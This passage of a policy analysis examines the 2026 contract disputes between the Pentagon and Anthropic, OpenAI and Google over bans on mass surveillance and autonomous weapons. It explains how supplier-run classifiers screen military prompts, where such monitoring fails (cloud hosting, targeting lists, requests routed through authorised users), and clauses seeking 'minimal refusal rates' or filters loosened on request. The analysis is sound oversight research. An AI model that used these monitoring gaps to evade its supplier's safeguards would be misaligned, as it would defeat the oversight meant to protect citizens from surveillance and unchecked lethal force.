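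| Anthropic's offer: all lawful uses except two | The same | Unsettled; its safeguards and on-site engineers were under discussion | Bans documented; the monitoring talks come from thezvi |
| Pentagon's demand: all lawful uses | The government, subject to the courts | The government | Documented |
| Pentagon's late-February draft | The government, which acknowledges existing law and policy | The government, perhaps only "as appropriate" | Michael's public statements |
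| Reported final compromise | Unclear; bulk data analysis allowed | Unclear | thezvi, partly from unnamed sources |

None of these terms gives Anthropic a clear right to see logs. Judge Lin's summary of the negotiations mentions no request for one, and Anthropic told the court that its usage policy gave it no special ability to oversee military operations. Anthropic would still have had to trust the Pentagon to follow an explicit ban, unless the talks about safeguards and engineers had produced something firmer.

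The wording also mattered because, according to thezvi, both sides believed that a supplier that had agreed to "all lawful use" could not then build safeguards to block a lawful request. An explicit ban would make the forbidden use a breach of contract, so the supplier could train the model to refuse it. thezvi warns that this legal view may be wrong. If it is right, a supplier that could not see any prompts still had good reason to fight for the ban, because the ban would let it train refusals into the model before delivery.

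Tillipman explains that the wording affects who interprets the rule. A ban written into the contract gives the supplier terms to interpret and invoke, while a promise to follow existing law leaves interpretation with the government. The government applies its view immediately, but a contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. Anthropic's version would have left this delay in place but given the company a better argument when the case was heard, provided the contract defined "mass surveillance", which is not a standard term in American law.

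### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

In March, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the disagreement in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic said Claude was not ready for safe use in two areas, and the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's board. Michael told CBS News that the government could not put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". A company can also rewrite its policy or change owners, so even if most citizens would welcome its current limits, they have no control over later ones. People with little sympathy for Hegseth share part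 of this worry. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military has limited capacity to oversee the models used in life-and-death decisions because it mostly rents its AI, and that the government should rebuild its own technical capacity.

Michael also argued that the military was already bound by law. If it used AI unlawfully, he said, "that's on us", and "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". However, according to Breaking Defense (2026), he accepted that AI should have appropriate safeguards against misuse, even by the Defense Department, as long as misuse was not defined too broadly.

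The most urgent argument concerned operations already under way. An officer might be using Claude to coordinate a defence against drones when a lawyer warns that the next step may count as autonomous warfare. If the contract bans that use without the supplier's consent, the officer has to stop, breach the contract or call Anthropic for permission. Michael told the court that Anthropic's December offer amounted to this, and in his memorandum on the supply-chain designation he called it "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The military could not easily switch to another model. A senior official conceded to Axios in February that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. The concern later became presidential policy in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which, according to Crowell & Moring, requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent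 use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system used for national security.

Anthropic replied that it had never sought such a role. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use ad hoc. Both sides would know the two limits before a war began, and the company could not switch off a model after delivering it. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policies.

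This answers the claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations one by one. It helps the officer with the drones less, because somebody still has to decide in the moment what "autonomous" means. Anthropic could have left that decision to the officer and argued about it afterwards, which is roughly how its existing terms worked. The Pentagon would have found it much harder to accept an exception that required a phone call.

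### Anthropic's case for keeping two limits

Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with what AI can do. Congress wrote the surveillance statutes when reading millions of records took huge numbers of people, which limited surveillance even where the law did not. In its complaint, Anthropic said that AI could also make more mistakes than older techniques and amplify their effects. It also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended.

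Michael said federal law already prevented mass surveillance, but the two sides may mean different things by "surveillance". If the law already barred everything Anthropic feared, a written ban would barely have restricted the Pentagon, and the reported fight over purchased data would be hard to explain. The Pentagon could argue more persuasively that Congress should decide whether the government may analyse data it can lawfully buy. Tillipman, who does not defend the Pentagon's approach, also thinks Congress and the courts should settle such questions. Until they do, an "all lawful uses" contract allows the government to analyse this data, and Anthropic did not want its product used for that.

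The argument over weapons was about engineering. Anthropic had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Such models sometimes produce confident but false statements and may give different answers to the same prompt. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence once they were reliable. He had offered the Pentagon joint research to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

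The Pentagon could reply that it tests models itself before approving them, and that its own policies already restrict autonomous weapons. Michael said the country had to prepare for what China was doing, so the department would never promise a company in writing that it would not be able to defend itself. But the Pentagon can change its own policies, and a written acknowledgement of them would have given Anthropic little protection if it did. In the January memorandum, Hegseth had ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, and had created a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Nobody has shown that the board would have waived the rules on autonomous weapons.

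The reliability argument supports only a temporary ban, since models improve and a later version might pass the tests. But the concern about surveillance would grow as models became more reliable, because they would make it easier to compile files on citizens.

Finally, Anthropic claimed the freedom any seller has to decide what it sells. "We don't want to sell something that we don't think is reliable," Amodei told CBS News, and he acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth also said the Pentagon could go elsewhere. He told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power". The two sides could therefore simply have parted. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier, and said Claude would remain available on the company's proposed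 terms for as long as the move required.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that a government can refuse to let a supplier set its policy and still leave the supplier free not to sell. That argument doesn't depend on the company being right about weapons or surveillance. But the Pentagon already depended on Claude, and Michael told CBS News that no company would remove software the department was using "until we have an alternative".

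### The ultimatum

At the end of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of Friday the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

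Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They were not strictly contradictory, because a customer can need a product and distrust its maker, but it would be strange to force a supplier suspected of sabotage to keep supplying the military. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, notes that the Biden administration had used the Act in 2023 to make AI companies hand over safety information. Forcing a company to provide a product would have gone considerably further.

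The Pentagon sent what it called its "best and final" offer on the night of the 25th. Amodei wrote to Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and Anthropic said it had made "virtually no progress" on either issue. Amodei said publicly on the 26th that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026). He set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. the next day and repeated the supply-chain threat, but did not mention the Defense Production Act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republican senator Thom Tillis called the Pentagon's handling of the matter unprofessional.

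By then each side distrusted the other's motives as well as its drafts. Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex". He later told Pirate Wires that he believed Anthropic had leaked the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. Michael had a possible conflict of interest. According to The Next Web, financial disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival. xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes".

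At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which Anthropic would challenge in court, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the status of the negotiations.

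## OpenAI's 2026 agreement: checks run by the supplier

On the evening of 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to thezvi, the talks had begun only two days earlier. OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, which lets the military use its models "for all lawful purposes". It said it could still enforce limits because it would run the safeguards itself. Anthropic's contract had contained explicit bans, but the company could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI's wording was weaker, but by its own account it would be able to see much more of how the military used its models.

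OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines, which bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI would offer its models only through the cloud and keep "full discretion" over its safety stack. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". The company said this design would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers.

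Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that the classifiers would screen military users' prompts and block any that seemed to cross a red line. OpenAI might also train the models to refuse such requests. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, contrasted this with Anthropic's approach and said that usage policies on their own "are not a guarantee of anything". thezvi objected that Claude Gov had a safety stack too. The court later found that Claude Gov's monitor could neither block a prompt nor report to Anthropic, which supports Mulligan on this point.

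OpenAI did not say at first what kind of contract it had signed. Tillipman criticised this omission because the contract type determines the remedies. Documents The Intercept later obtained show that the February terms amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists that award as an "other transaction agreement" and records an extension to June 2027. OpenAI can therefore inspect use or suspend service only where it negotiated the right to do so. The only remedy it has publicly described is termination if the government violates the terms.

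### What the classifiers could check

A classifier analyzes what users type and what the model answers. The three red lines differ in how much of a violation would appear in these exchanges.

| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording published in February | What the prompts could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the listed laws | Requests to trace or profile people, though often not their nationality or how the agency got the data |
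| Directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy requires human control | Requests about targets or weapon control, but not whether a person reviewed the answer before a strike |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | The request for a recommendation, but not whether an official thought about it or just accepted it |

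OpenAI's design would work best against the analyst in the earlier example, who uses phone-location records to build a file on a citizen. If the safety stack compares requests across sessions, it could detect that forty questions concern the same person and block further ones. OpenAI could also update the classifier after delivery to detect a new pattern of misuse, whereas Anthropic would have had to send a whole replacement model through government testing.

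In its published account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps logs, who receives alerts, what cleared employees may tell colleagues without clearances, or which company's data centres will run the models. OpenAI has a real verification right if a cleared team at the company reads the alerts and can report to its lawyers. If alerts stay on the classified network and only Pentagon staff may act on them, OpenAI can block requests but knows little more about its customer's conduct than Anthropic did.

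Classifiers are much less useful for the other two red lines. A source familiar with the Pentagon's talks with AI companies told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

The red lines are also broader than the published contract. OpenAI says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where law or policy requires human control. A classifier might therefore detect a use that crosses a red line without breaching the contract. If OpenAI does control the safety stack, it could refuse the request, but it could not terminate the agreement for a violation.

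### What cloud-only hosting prevents

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need its model on board, so a model that stays in the cloud cannot power one. Cloud hosting does rule out some uses. A drone cannot use a cloud model if it loses its radio link, which an enemy can jam. A military unit also cannot take a copy of the model into the field and use it where nobody screens the prompts.

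But as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out, an AI in the cloud can steer a drone just as a remote human pilot can. Transformer describes drones of the kind used in Ukraine in which a small vision program on a cheap on-board computer judges whether an object is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud. A ban on edge deployment keeps OpenAI's large models out of on-board work that armed forces would probably give to a small, fast program anyway.

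Anthropic had considered cloud-only hosting in its own talks but rejected it after a brief review, according to The Decoder. It reasoned that drones in combat can reach distant data centres through networks, and that the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme is moving computing power closer to the fighting. A rack of servers at a forward base may count as "cloud" and still do most of what OpenAI says requires edge deployment.

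Cloud hosting is an even weaker check on targeting. Suppose intelligence staff give a model in Virginia a day's drone footage and intercepted messages and ask it to rank two hundred possible targets. An officer approves the list, and aircraft carry out the strikes. The model stays in the cloud and the weapons are not autonomous by the usual definition, so none of OpenAI's safeguards against autonomous weapons clearly applies. If a new system then sent the list straight to the drones, that would probably cross the red line, and it would arguably be crossed if the officer began approving each target in three seconds. In either case, the requests reaching the data centre might look exactly the same as before. The Verge, which Transformer quotes, warned that OpenAI's technology could support every earlier step "with no guarantee a human oversees the final step".

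Cloud hosting is more valuable for monitoring, because requests pass through servers where OpenAI can screen them. OpenAI could not do this if the military ran its own copies of the models on laptops and drones.

### "All lawful purposes"

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract in February. It has said government rules prevent it from publishing the rest, because the contract covers a classified system. The Intercept (2026) summed up the public pitch by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "Trust me". When a reporter asked for specific contract language, the company sent links to Altman's statements.

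The first published sentence permits every lawful use that fits "applicable law", the Pentagon's "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that these qualifications add almost nothing, because "applicable law" repeats "lawful" and the Pentagon decides what its operations require. Established safety protocols for such systems don't exist yet, and the Pentagon would have a strong claim to write them.

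The Pentagon is also the first to decide what is lawful, and it may do so in secret. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) notes that the executive branch has never published its legal case for buying Americans' data without a warrant, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. The Pentagon could justify a use that OpenAI considers illegal with a legal opinion that OpenAI isn't allowed to read.

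The sentence on weapons depends on Pentagon policy as well as law. It cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten notes that the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, added that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants.

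The surveillance clause requires the Pentagon to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, the wiretapping law FISA, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence gathering) and other rules. Laperruque argues that these rules have rarely prevented large surveillance programmes. The government relied on a section of FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade, and on the executive order for programmes that gathered data on millions of people. The clause's "unconstrained monitoring" test is also weak, because nearly every government programme has some constraint.

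The February wording also did not mention the purchase of commercial data, a practice that had contributed to the failure of Anthropic's talks. The Pentagon could argue that records it had bought from a data broker were not "private information." Mulligan said that weekend that OpenAI could not protect against an agency buying commercial datasets, though she maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

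### The March additions

The deal drew heavy criticism from users and from OpenAI's own staff. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework it. On 2 March he announced new language, which the parties had agreed to but not yet formally signed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It says that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of these people, including through "commercially acquired" personal information.

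A lawyer could read "consistent with applicable laws" as saying that the ban agrees with the law, or as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure favours the second reading, which leaves interpretation with the government. Howard reported a similar opinion from the head of his law firm, who called applicable law "a moving target".

The word "intentionally" exempts surveillance that the government expects but does not aim for. Tillipman warns that the word could nullify the prohibition without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products. In an example Laperruque gives from before the deal, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans and could say it never meant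 to track any of them.

"Surveillance" is probably the most contested word in the clause. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, explained on X how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might evade the clause, and thezvi reprints the argument. FISA defines surveillance, roughly, as using a device to acquire the contents of communications. Because the clause cites FISA, the lawyer would say that it adopts this definition and that analysing purchased data is therefore not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid, but both suggest continuing activity, and tracking also suggests a particular target. A single search for everyone with a certain phone on a certain street one afternoon would then be neither. The lawyer would also use the odd phrase "the Department understands", which sounds weaker than a plain ban.

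This reading has a serious weakness. Courts usually try to give every word in a contract some effect, and the second sentence's mention of the "use" of commercially acquired information would have little effect if the clause covered only the interception of communications. Carson himself thought that the additions, if the Pentagon applied them in good faith, went beyond existing law and introduced a needed restriction. Bullock also called them a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance, but noted that they did nothing about autonomous weapons.

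The additions would help a lot in the analyst's case. Building a file on a named citizen over several weeks is deliberate, has a target and continues over time, so even Carson's evil lawyer would struggle to defend it. In February the same file, built from purchased records, might have been allowed. The additions do much less to stop an agency from running one search across everybody, which is closer to what most people mean by mass surveillance.

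OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. This exclusion matters because those agencies have the widest surveillance powers. Laperruque asks what would happen if a joint task force included NSA staff, or if an intelligence agency asked another military office to run its searches. A classifier could not easily detect the second case, because the request would come from an authorised user. Jack Poulson has written about a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, a military command that works closely with the NSA and may fall outside the exclusion.

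The additions make the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. Bullock asked why the department would accept from OpenAI something so close to what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the earlier dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'". Tillipman attributes the different treatment to OpenAI tying its limits to legal authorities that the government interprets, while Anthropic wanted a ban of its own. That probably explains much of the difference, but the official also accused Anthropic of pursuing "personal vendettas", so hostility may have played a role too.

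### Whether the text fixes the law at signing

OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that use of its models must meet those standards even if the rules change later. When asked on X whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law at the time of use, Mulligan replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

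The published text attaches no date to "all lawful purposes" or "applicable law". Only Directive 3000.09 has a date, 25 January 2023, and Howard and Versweyveld argue that the sentence containing it describes what the directive requires without making the directive a term of the contract. thezvi sees some case for reading that date as binding, but no similar case for the surveillance paragraph. Bullock, however, thought the contract did seem to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. Mulligan's intention would matter in court mainly if the Pentagon had shared it, and the Pentagon has published no statement like hers.

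Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a line of Supreme Court cases, which support their argument less well. In one, a railway had promised a couple free travel for life, and Congress later banned free passes. The Court held in 1911 that the promise was unenforceable. In that case the law had become stricter and made the promised act illegal, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that the Pentagon will relax its rules. Relaxing them would not make it illegal for the department to keep using one company's product under the old standard, and a promise to do so would not limit what laws Congress could pass.

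Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing competitors, and Congress then abolished those rules. They cite the case because the banks' contracts required the banks to obey "applicable" law, which the Court took to include later laws. The banks still won, because the government had to pay for breaking its promise. So a well-drafted clause that fixed today's standards might at least entitle OpenAI to compensation if those standards changed. Companies write such clauses mostly in international investment agreements, and the part of the contract OpenAI has published contains none.

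Locking in the 2023 weapons directive would not achieve much. It already permits autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews and tests, and the Pentagon decides how much human judgment is appropriate.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's account of the agreement contains two promises that can conflict. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI has full discretion over a safety stack that refuses requests. These promises would conflict if the Pentagon's lawyers approved the one-afternoon phone search in Carson's example and OpenAI's classifier blocked it.

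Altman told employees on 27 February that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to a source at the meeting and a written summary cited in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who answered questions for the company on X, also suggested that the safeguards could block some lawful uses. According to Astral Codex Ten, letting the model refuse tasks is the only one of OpenAI's methods that might work, and it is strange that the company neither emphasised it nor published the clause that guarantees it.

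The published wording is compatible with OpenAI's answer. The Pentagon "may use" the system for all lawful purposes, which gives it permission but doesn't guarantee that the system will perform every lawful task. Similarly, someone who rents a van for any lawful purpose has no claim against the owner if the van won't go faster than 70 miles an hour. On this reading, the two promises are consistent unless another part of the contract specifies how readily the model must comply with requests.

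Critics think the Pentagon would win a dispute over a blocked request. The Verge's source said that once the government decides an action is legal, OpenAI's classifiers "wouldn't be allowed" to block it. According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's talks had assumed the same. Tillipman leaves the legal question open but infers from Hegseth's January memorandum that the department would not want a model that refuses lawful requests; a supplier could therefore lose the department's business even if it had the right to refuse.

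Altman's later remarks suggest that he understood this. He told staff on 3 March that they "do not get to make operational decisions". According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*, he said an employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* reports that at the same meeting he said he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

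These remarks are consistent with his promise about refusals, because a company can stay out of arguments over particular wars and still sell a model that won't compile files on Americans. But the safeguard depends on the company having the best model, so it would weaken if competitors caught up.

OpenAI seems to have the advantage in the short run. If it runs the classifier, a blocked request stays blocked until OpenAI changes something, regardless of the contract's terms, and the Pentagon has to complain or use another model. This gives OpenAI more power during an operation than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Tillipman writes that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. That explanation fits the contract language but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ability to update its safety stack at will. An officer coordinating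 a defence against drones would object to a classifier's mistaken refusal at least as much as to a lawyer's warning about Anthropic's usage policy.

In the longer term, the Pentagon has the stronger position. It can ask for a looser classifier, move the work to a more willing supplier or let the agreement expire. If an update makes the model refuse more often, the Pentagon could also object under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum meant to stop suppliers from degrading national security AI.

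### What the released documents add

In September 2026, the papers from The Intercept's freedom-of-information lawsuit provided some information about both what OpenAI can check and how readily its models must comply with requests.

The amendment dated 27 February has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out its entire text. The section may well contain the rights behind OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines, but it could equally cover the Pentagon's oversight of its own system. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. Its absence is weak evidence about those companies, because The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts that put their models on classified networks.

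Under the same amendment, OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings including, but not limited to, combatant commands", which are the headquarters that run military operations. Engineers there could learn far more about how officers use a model than any classifier could detect, including whether anyone really reviews a list of targets. However, the clause assigns them to help government staff set up and use the system, and the readable part does not make them inspectors. An engineer who relies on a command's goodwill every day will also find it awkward to report that command. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's people be meaningfully "in the loop" on sensitive work.

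The most disputed document is P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It requires OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

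OpenAI's best argument about the two promises is that permission to use a model for all lawful purposes doesn't oblige the supplier to make the model comply with requests. A clause requiring "minimal" refusals would weaken that argument because it comes close to creating such an obligation. OpenAI could still argue that "minimal" leaves room for its three red lines.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the signed agreement did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase did not appear "in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's denial is narrower because it covers only active contracts.

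The government gave conflicting accounts of the document, which makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version". A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" in the records, promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

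An innocent mistake is quite possible. The parties may have revised P00003 before signing it on 6 February, and a records officer may have released the wrong file under the same number. OpenAI's denial was specific and unqualified, which would be reckless if a court might soon force the release of a signed copy that disproved it. But the lawyer's first confirmation and the February signatures are real evidence against a mistake, and only the signed text would settle the question.

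Even if the clause was only a draft, the Pentagon wanted it. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording, which came within weeks of Hegseth's order to use models without restrictive usage policies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean something more modest, such as a model that refuses only requests that cross OpenAI's three red lines, and so might refuse very rarely. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise airstrikes, and a military customer would naturally want a model that doesn't decline.

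The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the text beneath it. The Justice Department lawyer promised to provide the "correct document" for P00003 but gave no date, and there was no public sign of it by early December 2026.

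## Google's 2026 agreement: limits without a right to check or veto

Google signed an agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). OpenAI had accepted the military's "all lawful purposes" wording but said it would run the safeguards itself. Google accepted nearly the same wording and reportedly promised to adjust its safeguards when the government asked.

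### The reported terms

Outsiders know the agreement's text only through press reports. The Information, a technology news site, published the main terms, citing a person familiar with the matter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" term.

Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the agreement's two most important passages. The first deals with autonomous weapons, including software that selects targets, and with domestic mass surveillance. It states that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either purpose, and it ends with an exception for use under "appropriate human oversight and control". Under the second, Google has no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The agreement otherwise lets the Pentagon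 use Google's Gemini models for any lawful government purpose and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters on request.

Because the exception comes last, it could apply to both uses or only to weapons. If it applies to both, mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with suitable human supervision.

It is also unclear which contract the deal amended. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* names Google's $200 million contract, one of the four prototype agreements of 2025. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. If eWeek is right, the amended contract is an other transaction agreement, and Google has few remedies beyond those it negotiated.

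The sentence about vetoes denies Google control, but it doesn't rule out a right to information, such as a monthly usage report. None of the reporting mentions such a right, and Google's staff assumed there would be none. On the day of the signing, more than 600 of them wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warning that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

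### Why "should not" binds no one

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who also analysed OpenAI's contract, wrote that the words "should not" impose "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". "Shall not" or "will not" would be a promise, and breaking it would breach the contract. "Should not" expresses a preference and "not intended for" describes the product's purpose, so a use that goes against either phrase would not be a breach.

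Google's lawyers might argue that the sentence, which begins with "the parties agree", records a shared understanding that should guide how a court reads "lawful government purpose". But the Pentagon would cite the sentence on vetoes, and the parties agreed only that something should not happen.

Even with stronger verbs, the sentence would have been vague about human oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to act between the identification of a target and the order to fire. An officer who approved two hundred targets on the morning of a strike might meet the requirement.

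Anthropic's two bans were also trust-based terms, because the company had no way to check compliance. But if a newspaper had published the analyst's file on a private citizen, Anthropic could have claimed a breach. Google would have no claim under its "should not" sentence, even if it had the same file and every prompt behind it. If the agency had bought the location records legally, the work might well be a lawful government purpose. Google therefore depends on the government's good faith both to learn of such a use and to end it.

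The duty to adjust filters also weakens Google's technical safeguards. It has legitimate uses, since a bomb-disposal team needs answers about explosives that a consumer filter might block. But Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, a lawful request overrides the classifier, a point OpenAI's published text left open. The press has paraphrased this clause without quoting it, so the duty to "help" may be narrower than Bullock thinks. It might cover changing filter settings, for instance, but not retraining the model to refuse less.

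Bullock also warned that the unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undo its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged from the available evidence that Google's terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

Google had a stricter draft available. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote 25 pages of contract standards and oversight rules that spring. He later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

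| Issue | Google's terms as reported | Turner's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the limit | The system "should not be used" | The system "will not be used" |
| Human control of weapons | "Appropriate", with no reported definition | An identifiable person judges each engagement independently; a pace too fast for real review fails the test |
| Surveillance | "Domestic mass surveillance", with no reported definition | No profiling of people from bulk data unless they are already individual subjects of investigation; purchased data counts |
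| Information | No reported right | Usage data, cleared company staff, the government's legal memoranda and a neutral auditor |
| Safeguards | Google helps adjust them on request | The supplier keeps its monitoring tools; it may loosen refusals after a review |
| Remedy | No right to control or veto lawful decisions | The supplier can suspend service within 72 hours and may terminate for a confirmed violation |

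The proposal would have caught the analyst, whether or not the phone records came from a data broker. It also makes permission depend on where the model runs. On an air-gapped network, where the supplier cannot monitor anything, the military would get only narrow models for jobs such as translation or maintenance, under one-year licences.

The neutral auditor is the most useful part of Turner's proposal for a classified setting, because Google would not have to read military prompts itself. The suspension right is the hardest to defend, because seventy-two hours is too slow to prevent a strike and the Pentagon had just objected to any power to suspend in Anthropic's case. Turner foresaw resistance and allowed for milder restrictions where a shutdown would endanger people. His internal review body could only advise on contracts, so Google's leadership could have adopted the whole scheme and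 still signed the April deal.

Turner resigned over that deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, referred the draft to two senior policy staff, and that Turner never received an assessment. He agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but thinks Google should then have turned down the deal.

### Google's defence and its staff's objections

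Google told reporters that it supported a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It described itself as one of a "broad consortium" of companies that serve national security. It could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had faced consequences for refusing.

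Managers also reassured staff that Google was only providing "API access" to its commercial models, on industry-standard terms. An API lets other software send requests to a model. With an ordinary API, those requests go to the supplier, which can scan them. Turner thinks the reassurance is misleading because no commander would send mission details to Google's commercial servers. He guesses that Google delivers machines to a secure military data centre and the military's software sends its requests to those machines.

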